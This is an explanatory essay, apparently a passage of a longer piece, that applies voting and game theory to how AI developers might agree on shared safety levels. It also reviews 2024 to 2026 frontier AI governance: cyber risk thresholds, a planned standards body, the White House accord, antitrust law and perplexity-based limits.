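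When the prize is many rounds away, developers that act safely do better, as do those that start safely and then copy their rival's previous move. A rival that acts unsafely has more to lose from being copied when many rounds remain. How much members stand to lose in later rounds also determines whether a group can keep to its decisions without anyone to enforce them.

### When majority voting can sustain itself

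No court can force a sovereign country to obey a vote. In *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (working paper 2003, journal version 2006), Maggi and Morelli asked which voting rules countries would follow without being forced. In their main model, a joint action succeeds only if all N members take part, as with a weakest-link good. Success is worth B to each member. By taking part, a member loses either a low amount, θ_L, or a high amount, θ_H, where θ_L < B < θ_H. Only the member knows which amount it would lose.

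If members face a single decision and have no means of enforcement, they do best by acting only when everyone votes in favour. A member that would lose too much by taking part would refuse whatever the vote. Unanimity therefore requires only coordination, while majority rule also requires a way to keep the minority from defecting.

Repeated decisions can provide this. The members may agree that, if anyone defects, they will never act together again. A member that has lost a vote then compares what it would save now with the value of future cooperation, and complies if

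θ_H − B ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × U(q)

Here, q is the number of votes needed, U(q) is a member's average gain per decision when q votes are needed, and δ is the weight the member gives to the next decision relative to the current one. δ is lower if the member is impatient, decisions are rare, or the member may soon leave the group.

Suppose five members each gain 1 from an action, but each also loses either 0.5 or 1.6 by taking part, with equal probability. A supporter then has a net gain of 0.5 and an opponent a net loss of 0.6, so the total gain is positive if at least three members support the action.

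| Votes needed | Average gain per member | Smallest δ at which the minority complies |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.078 | 0.885 |
| 4 | 0.059 | 0.910 |
| 5 | 0.016 | none needed |

Raising the threshold from three votes to four makes compliance harder to sustain, because an opponent still saves 0.6 by defecting but cooperation is worth less. The best choice is therefore either unanimity or the rule that would be best with full enforcement, which here is a simple majority.

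Members that usually agree can sustain majority voting more easily, because cooperation is worth more to them. If all five members have the same cost half of the time, the smallest δ that sustains majority voting falls from 0.885 to 0.785. Frequent decisions also help. A yearly δ of 0.8 is too low for a simple majority in the original example, but it corresponds to a monthly δ of about 0.98, so monthly decisions of the same size would sustain majority voting.

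Maggi and Morelli also show that it can be best to require unanimity for high-stakes issues and a majority for the rest. The European Union does this by requiring unanimity for foreign policy and a majority for most other matters. Payments to the losing side make majority voting possible at lower values of δ. But members can refuse to pay, and a member that favours an action may vote against it to collect compensation.

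AI developers may give little weight to the future if they expect the race to end soon. A developer that thinks it will have a decisive lead in two years has little reason to fear losing its rivals' cooperation after that. Under the theory, unanimity is then the only workable rule. Starting from no checks, A to E would unanimously agree to only one check. Placing phantoms at 7 would not help, because A would refuse to comply with that default as well.

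Patience alone would not solve the problem either. Maggi and Morelli assume that members do not know which side of future issues they will be on, so a member that loses today expects to win often enough later. But developer A knows that it will want fewer checks than the others every time.

In the weakest-link version of the example, suppose the others threaten to stop all checks for good if A drops to level 1. A's cost would then be 3.00 in every later period. At a shared level of 2, A's cost is 2.75, so dropping to level 1 would lower its cost by 0.25 once but raise it by 0.25 in each later period. A complies if δ is at least one half. At a shared level of 3, A's cost is already 3.38, which is more than it would be with no checks, so no value of δ is high enough to make A comply.

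Even at level 2, the threat is hard to believe. E would lose 700 units per period by carrying it out, compared with 351 if everyone settled at level 1, A's favourite level. Maggi and Morelli acknowledge that members would have a strong incentive to reconsider a permanent punishment once it began.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similarly discouraging result for two companies that can change their speed of development at any time. It considers equilibria in which their decisions depend only on the current state of the race. If the danger is low enough, racing at full speed is one of these equilibria, and none of them keeps two equally advanced companies at the pace of safety research permanently. Racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety research advances almost as fast as the companies can.

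### The cost of leaving

An agreement can last even among impatient members if leaving it causes a large enough loss. A's own checks and expected losses total 2.5 when it acts alone at level 1, 3.4 in a group at level 3 and 7.0 in a group at level 7. Leaving must therefore cause A an additional loss of at least 0.9 for the group to keep level 3, and at least 4.5 to keep level 7.

These figures assume that A's departure exposes everyone, including A, to the risk of level 1. If each company's agents instead cause a separate fifth of the danger, A still benefits from the others' checks after leaving, so larger penalties are needed.

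| Developer | Level 3, weakest link | Level 3, separate risks | Level 7, weakest link | Level 7, separate risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 6.4 |
| B | 0.3 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 5.8 |
| C | 0.0 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 4.8 |
| D | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 3.1 |

E never gains by running fewer checks than these levels require. If risks are separate, it would prefer to run more than three, and a common floor allows that.

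At level 7, four of the five developers would leave if they lost nothing by leaving, including D, which prefers level 7 to level 3. The median level is easier to sustain than the level with the lowest total cost, but A and B would still leave at the median.

Competition can raise these amounts considerably. Suppose the five developers divide a market worth 30 units per period according to Polborn's formula with α = 1. If A's agents can work twice as fast once it leaves, its share of the market rises from one fifth to one third, a gain of 4 units. The penalty for leaving level 3 must then be at least 4.9 units instead of 0.9. If A cheats secretly and the others catch it only 10% of the time, the penalty must be ten times as large.

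The penalty must also fall on the developer that leaves. A greater shared danger does not deter a company that expects a rival to create that danger anyway. The group could instead exclude a departing member from something valuable, such as shared incident records or technical tools. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses a pact of this kind, in which a technological leader shares some discoveries with a rival that agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. The pact can hold without outside enforcement, but when the rewards for being ahead are high, it prevents a race only for certain sizes of the gap between leader and rival.

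E could also pay the others to stay. In the weakest-link case, keeping A, B, C and D at level 7 would take 11.7 units per period. E's total cost would be 24.2, compared with 351 if the group returned to level 1. E would have a strong reason to keep paying, since missing one payment could end an agreement that saves it about 327 units per period. If E paid only after the others had complied, they would also have a reason to comply.

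Agreeing on the payment amounts is difficult. Any one developer can bring everyone down to its own safety level, so each could demand far more than it would lose. E may also lack the cash, as with Clarke's payments. Still, when one developer has so much more at stake than the others, paying them is more promising than threatening them.

### One commitment for everyone

Climate negotiators face a similar problem, because countries can leave a climate agreement and still benefit from other countries' efforts. In 2014, the American economist Martin Weitzman argued that countries should negotiate a single minimum price on carbon emissions instead of a separate limit for each country. He later proposed that a world climate assembly choose the price by majority vote. A higher price would cost each country more but would also require every other country to do more. Each country's preferred price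 balances these two effects, so the countries can vote on one number, as the developers do.

Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*, tested a single common commitment in the laboratory, but not majority voting. Groups of four people could invest in a common project. Everyone gained if all invested, but each person earned more by investing nothing. The four differed in their money, costs and benefits. They first decided whether to join a negotiation, then made proposals and could commit to an agreement. Finally, everyone chose how much to invest.

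Schmidt and Ockenfels compared three kinds of negotiation. In the first, each participant committed to an amount they chose themselves, as countries did in the Paris Agreement. In the second, participants had to agree unanimously on an amount tailored to each person, as negotiators attempted for the Kyoto Protocol. In the third, each participant proposed one minimum for everyone, and the lowest proposal became binding. The results with enforceable commitments come from 212 people, who each took part in five groups.

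| Result with enforcement | Individual commitments | Tailored commitments | One minimum for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who joined the negotiation | 83% | 88% | 82% |
| Average commitment, as a share of the social optimum | 40% | 33% | 73% |
| Average investment, as a share of the social optimum | 45% | 48% | 83% |

The tailored commitments did poorly mainly because only 43% of those negotiations ended in agreement. When participants agreed, their commitments averaged 87% of the social optimum. With one minimum for all, those who joined committed to 89% of the optimum on average, and 96% when all four people joined.

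Schmidt and Ockenfels attribute the success of the single minimum to its reciprocity. Proposing more than the lowest proposal carries no risk, because nobody has to invest more than anyone else, and the person with the lowest proposal can raise everyone's contribution by raising it. A person therefore never does worse by proposing the minimum they want everyone to meet than by proposing something else.

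The single minimum also worked better than the other two methods when nobody could enforce the agreement, although standard theory predicts no investment in that case. However, it gained the most from enforcement. Developers that meet repeatedly might do better without enforcement than these subjects, whose groups changed at random. But companies with shareholders may be less willing than individuals to make sacrifices because others do.

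For AI developers, the experiment supports negotiating one shared safety level before trying to set a separate one for each company. It gives much less support for letting the lowest proposal decide that level. In the experiment's theoretical solution, even the lowest proposal reaches the social optimum if at least three people join. Among A to E, the lowest proposal would be one check, but the total cost is lowest at seven. No participant's interests in the experiment differed from the group's as much as A's do.

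Participation also matters more for a weakest-link good than it did in the experiment, where three people could still achieve a great deal if the fourth stayed out. If five developers each had an independent 82% chance of joining, all five would join only 37% of the time. The rest of the time, an outsider could undo the members' efforts.

Safety checks may also be harder to verify than the investments in the experiment, which everyone measured in the same units. If A agreed to three checks but ran the same cheap language model three times, it would comply with the agreed number while providing little more protection than a single check. Developers that want to enforce a common level would therefore have to agree on what counts as a check and let someone inspect how each company runs its checks.

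## Shared thresholds among AI developers, 2024 to December 2026

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI developers agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish thresholds beyond which it would consider severe risks from its systems intolerable without adequate precautions. Each company set its own thresholds, and the commitments included no procedure for combining them.

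Two years later, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found that the companies' thresholds still differed substantially and often relied on internal tests that outsiders could not check. It cites METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which found that of twelve published safety policies, nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment and eight gave conditions for halting development.

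The companies acknowledge that they depend on one another. Google DeepMind expects its framework to protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. OpenAI considers how much risk its model adds to the risk other developers already create. A company that reasons this way may relax its safeguards because a rival has already relaxed its own.

### Three companies' thresholds for cyberattacks

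Anterola and colleagues compared the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as they stood in July 2026.

| Company | Date of framework | When a model crosses the cyber threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | February 2026 | No threshold |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | It helps with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| OpenAI, "High" | April 2025 | It removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, either by running whole operations against fairly well-defended targets or by finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities |
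| OpenAI, "Critical" | April 2025 | Without human help, it exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or it plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |

An earlier version of Anthropic's framework described dangerous cyber abilities but put off choosing a threshold. The February version dropped the category. Anthropic still tests its models for these abilities, but no result commits it to adding safeguards.

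Google DeepMind's threshold and OpenAI's "High" describe roughly the same harm, so Anterola and colleagues think the companies could agree at that level. Neither of the other companies has an equivalent of OpenAI's "Critical". Even the two similar thresholds differ, because OpenAI's measures what a model can do and Google DeepMind's measures the harm that would follow.

When one threshold is based on capability and another on harm, it can be impossible to say which is stricter. Suppose model M would add $20 billion of harm a year if anyone could use it, but its developer keeps it in-house, which reduces the harm to $0.4 billion. Model N is less capable and would add $2 billion with the same public access, but its developer publishes the trained model for anyone to copy and modify, which raises the harm to $3 billion. A capability threshold between the two models restricts only M, while a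 harm threshold of $1 billion restricts only N. A group that receives one threshold of each kind therefore can't rank them from lax to strict and find a median.

### Expected harm as a common scale

Anterola and colleagues propose to translate such thresholds into expected harm. For each kind of attack, the expected harm per year is

H = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the harm from each success. The harm that AI adds is the difference between H with AI and H without it, summed over all kinds of attack. They multiply this by an exposure factor, which is 1 if the public can use the model through the developer's interface. The factor is lower if the developer restricts access and can be higher if it publishes the model.

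Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, 5% succeed, and each success costs $200,000. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If AI doubles the number of attempts and raises the success rate to 8%, the expected harm rises by $220 million to $320 million. Restricting access so that the exposure factor is 0.1 would cut the additional harm to $22 million.

Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year without AI, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Laws in California and New York define catastrophic risk partly by a loss of more than $1 billion. The researchers calculate that, for a model about as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access to keep the additional harm below $1 billion. This implies that public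 access would add about $67 billion in harm a year. If cybercrime cost only $100 billion without AI, the permitted exposure would be about 7.5%.

These figures are illustrative, since Anterola and colleagues chose many of the inputs themselves, including the exposure factors. They also note that the $1 billion in California's law refers to one incident, not a year's total. But the method does let companies compare their thresholds on a single scale.

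The median rule requires the companies to agree only on which of two thresholds is stricter, not on how to measure the distance between them. Suppose three companies would tolerate additional harm of $0.1 billion, $1 billion and $5 billion a year. The median is $1 billion whether they compare dollars or logarithms of dollars. The average is $2.03 billion if they average the dollar amounts, but $0.79 billion if they average the logarithms and convert the result back to dollars.

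### A floor that outsiders can test

For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues also propose a common floor that does not depend on the dollar figures. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once its model could complete a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. All developers would use the same test and the same limit of 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text a model processes. The limit matters because models succeed more often when they can process more text. No model released before 2026 completed the attack. In ten attempts each, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it twice and Claude Mythos Preview six times.

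The floor would take effect when the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate was above zero. Anterola and colleagues want to prevent one lucky run from triggering it, but their formula allows this because the lower end is above zero whenever the model succeeds at least once. With one success in ten attempts, for instance, the lower end is 0.25%.

The number of attempts therefore determines how strict the floor is. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of triggering it in ten attempts (1 − 0.95^10) and a 92% chance in fifty. Developers with different risk tolerances would probably want different numbers of attempts, and they could use the median rule to choose one.

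The method works less well for biological weapons, because there is too little evidence to support a number. There, it mainly identifies what researchers would need to find out. AI that automates AI research involves no particular kind of attack to model, so Anterola and colleagues would instead measure the usual rate of AI progress and check whether a new model breaks the trend. They believe such a floor would already cover what all three companies say about this risk.

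Independent testers could already check whether developers meet the shared minimum for cyber risk, but nobody could enforce it. California's law penalises developers for breaking their own frameworks, but not for having frameworks that fall below a shared minimum, so a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less in its framework.

### The planned standards body and the White House accord

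In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a US organisation, funded mostly by the industry, that would test the most powerful AI systems before release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. Six days later, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and common procedures for reporting incidents.

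Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch an organisation by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) summarises press reports that it would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration.

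The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA, which most American brokers must join. The planned authority would have no such supervision, and its founders have not said how it would enforce its standards. As of early December 2026, they do not appear to have published a voting rule.

The authority's membership could matter as much as its voting rule. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the largest American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He wrote that the dispute was about who writes the rules and who can take part. Under the median rule with equal votes, a standards body founded by constructed developers C, D and E would choose level 5. If A and B could also vote, it would choose level 3. A body of only A, B and C would choose level 2.

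The White House took a different approach, a voluntary accord that several large technology companies signed on 29 September. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the companies agreed to four layers of control: monitoring their models during training and deployment, having an internal team verify that the monitoring works, hiring outside auditors, and having an independent board committee review the results. These layers do not set a common safety level. If developer A decided that one check was enough, an auditor could confirm that the check worked as A intended.

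The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism either. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, points out that companies may choose their own auditors, but that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could act against a company that broke its public promises. Like California's law, FTC action would hold a company only to its own promises.

### What antitrust law allows

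Developers who agree on a safety level also have to consider antitrust law. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh a technical standard's harm to competition against its benefits, but they treat an agreement among rivals that does nothing but limit output as automatically illegal. Developers could therefore defend a common safety test more easily than a common limit on how capable their models may become.

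Arguing that the limit makes the public safer may not be enough. An association of engineers banned competitive bidding, arguing that competition on price would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). Developers would be making a similar argument if they said they had to restrain competition because it makes AI dangerous.

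*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned a vote on a safety standard. Producers of steel pipes for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join a private fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic pipes. The proposal to approve them lost 394 to 390. The Supreme Court held that the leading steel producer was not immune from antitrust liability. Companies may generally lobby a government for rules that hurt their rivals, but the association was not a government. A standards body for AI could prevent this by giving each company a fixed number of votes.

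OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman has said that his company does not need an antitrust exemption before it addresses AI safety (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). That is easy to accept for steps such as giving outside evaluators access to its offices, but less clear for an agreement among the leading laboratories to limit the pace of AI progress, which Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei hopes to see. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to obtain regulations that protect them from competition. Direct payments, such as those E might offer competitors to run more checks, would probably attract even more suspicion.

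### Perplexity as a shared scale

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a scale for common limits. It uses perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability p_t to the token that actually comes next at position t, its log-perplexity over T tokens is

L = −(1/T) × (log p_1 + … + log p_T)

A lower value means better predictions. Pachocki reported about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and said that a model at about 0.76 had begun to solve open mathematical problems. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) adds that OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If these values use natural logarithms, 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the correct token, and 0.69 corresponds to 50%.

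Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could better monitor and understand AI behaviour. He did not say what the first limit should be or when it should take effect, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*. His example of the progress needed was a successor to the tools that monitor a model's written reasoning. But International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that he did not specify how to measure this progress or who would verify it.

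Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, repeated the proposal on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far AI can surpass people, and they want developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first, developers would mainly have to show that they could still monitor their models. Altman and Brockman did not name a level either. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes a post in which Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

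Perplexity is a single number, so companies could take the median of their preferred limits. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) considers it a good candidate for one of the measures for tracking AI progress.

OpenAI's figures come from its own code, which other companies cannot use to test their models. Mint's *Explained* lists the weaknesses that Pachocki acknowledges, including the difficulty of comparing laboratories that use different data. A company that chose its own test could also make its model appear less capable by choosing text that was harder to predict. The companies would need a common test that none of them had trained on, perhaps one held by an independent laboratory.

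Pachocki also expects each small improvement in perplexity to bring a larger gain in intelligence as perplexity approaches its unknown minimum. This would distort an average of the companies' preferred limits, but not the median. A more serious weakness is that letting a model reason step by step makes it much more capable without lowering its perplexity. Companies could therefore stay within the limit while their models became more dangerous, so Pachocki would combine perplexity with other measurements.

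Even a perfect scale would not guarantee single-peaked preferences. Suppose a limit bars developers from training new models below a certain log-perplexity but lets them keep existing ones. The leading company has reached 0.76 and its closest rival 0.80. A limit of 0.80 would preserve the leader's advantage, and a limit of 0.70 would let the leader keep improving its models. A limit of 0.76 would stop the leader while its rival caught up. The leader might therefore rank 0.80 first, 0.70 second and 0.76 last, which is not single-peaked because the middle limit is the least preferred.

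If the rival preferred the laxest limit and then the middle one, while a cautious third company preferred the middle limit and then the strictest, the three companies' votes would form a cycle, like those of F, G and H. Applying the limit to existing models as well as new ones would remove the leader's reason for its ranking.

### A common floor or one level for all

Anterola and colleagues want a common minimum safety level. Amodei wants a similar arrangement in law, with federal minimum requirements and states free to adopt stricter ones, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

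Unlike a single level for everyone, a floor lets developers run more checks than the minimum. If the five constructed developers each applied their preferred shared level to their own agents, a floor of three checks would require only A and B to run more. C would run three checks, D five and E nine. If each developer's agents again caused a fifth of the danger, E's cost would be 66.1, compared with 90.5 if everyone had to run exactly three checks.

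But D and E would not stay at those levels if they minimised their own costs. E would save two units by dropping from nine checks to seven and bear only 0.8 units more risk, because most of the risk its agents create falls on the others. D would drop from five checks to three for the same reason. Without a floor, each of the five would run as many checks as it would if they gave up the review service.

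The table compares the safety level each developer would choose on its own, the single level it would want everyone to use, and the minimum level it would want everyone to meet.

| Developer | Level it would run with no floor | Preferred single level | Preferred floor | Cost at single level 3 | Cost at floor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3.38 | 3.30 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3.75 | 3.61 |
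| C | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4.50 | 4.22 |
| D | 2 | 5 | 4 or 5 | 8.00 | 7.06 |
| E | 7 | 9 | 9 | 90.50 | 78.09 |
| Total | | | | 110.13 | 96.29 |

A and B ask for fewer checks when the group is choosing a floor than when it is choosing a level everyone must use. A would accept one check as a common level, but it prefers no floor because C, D and E would check their own agents anyway. The median is 3 in both cases. Every developer is better off with the floor than with the common level, since E runs seven checks instead of three. The median rule also remains strategy-proof, because each developer is worse off the further the floor moves from the one it prefers.

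The group must ask developers which floor they prefer, not infer it from how they already behave. The median level they would choose on their own is 1, and a floor of 1 would lead to a total cost of 279.5. Companies' published thresholds could mislead a standards body in the same way, because each company chose its thresholds without knowing that its rivals would match them.

Anthropic's plans show a similar gap. Amodei wants the law to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a powerful new model to help build its successors, but Anthropic plans to try a wait of 14 days. The shorter wait may be a cautious first trial, but a company could also sincerely want everyone to wait longer than it would wait alone.

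A developer that exceeds the floor may also lose business. Suppose each check above a floor of 3 slows E's agents by 5%, and the five developers divide a market worth 30 units in proportion to the speed of their agents. Running seven checks would lower E's share from a fifth to a sixth and cost it one unit. E would stop at six checks, because the seventh would cost it 1.26 units, including lost business, and reduce its expected losses by only 1.09. A higher floor would slow E's rivals too, so E has another reason to ask for one.

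OpenAI and Anthropic have accepted some of these disadvantages. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which Altman and Brockman say did real harm to its competitive position. Anthropic has postponed the first stage of training its next major model by at least six weeks.

If safety is a weakest-link good, a floor has no advantage over a single level. All five developers would choose the minimum, just as all players in Polborn's model match the most reckless one, so the developers' preferred floors would again be 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9.

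### Shared evidence and binding rules

The companies' preferences also depend on evidence they do not share. Altman and Brockman say OpenAI makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Companies also hold private records of their own systems' failures, so the assumption of private values is unrealistic. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Those evaluators could help by publishing what they learn about the dangers, like the trusted laboratory in the example of X, Y and Z.

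The expected-harm method would also let companies separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about risk tolerance. Suppose two companies would both tolerate $1 billion of additional harm a year, but one expects a release to cause $0.5 billion and the other expects $4 billion. In a vote on the release, they would appear to have different risk tolerances. If they instead voted on how much harm to tolerate and left the estimate to independent experts, they would agree. They would still need to trust the experts, since the choice of inputs can make the estimate several times higher or lower.

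A vote would achieve little if companies could ignore the result. Amodei supports voluntary agreements such as the White House accord but argues that one company backing out of its promises is enough to endanger the public. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that he thinks only a law can ensure widespread compliance. His outline of 30 November would require companies to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further, and would let the government block models that failed independent tests.

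Others want stricter limits or want someone else to set them. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Senator Maria Cantwell wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to develop the standards, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but Stanton thinks the White House may respond coolly (*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026).

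Australia announced in November that it would pass binding rules with significant penalties. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government has not yet specified thresholds for deciding which companies and models the rules will cover.

A bill that Anthropic has drafted for Congress would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of at least $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring at least 50 people, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*. A court would still have to decide how probable such a disaster must be. A 1% chance of killing 5,000 people has the same expected death toll as the certain death of 50, but developers with different attitudes to risk might disagree about whether to stop a model in either case.
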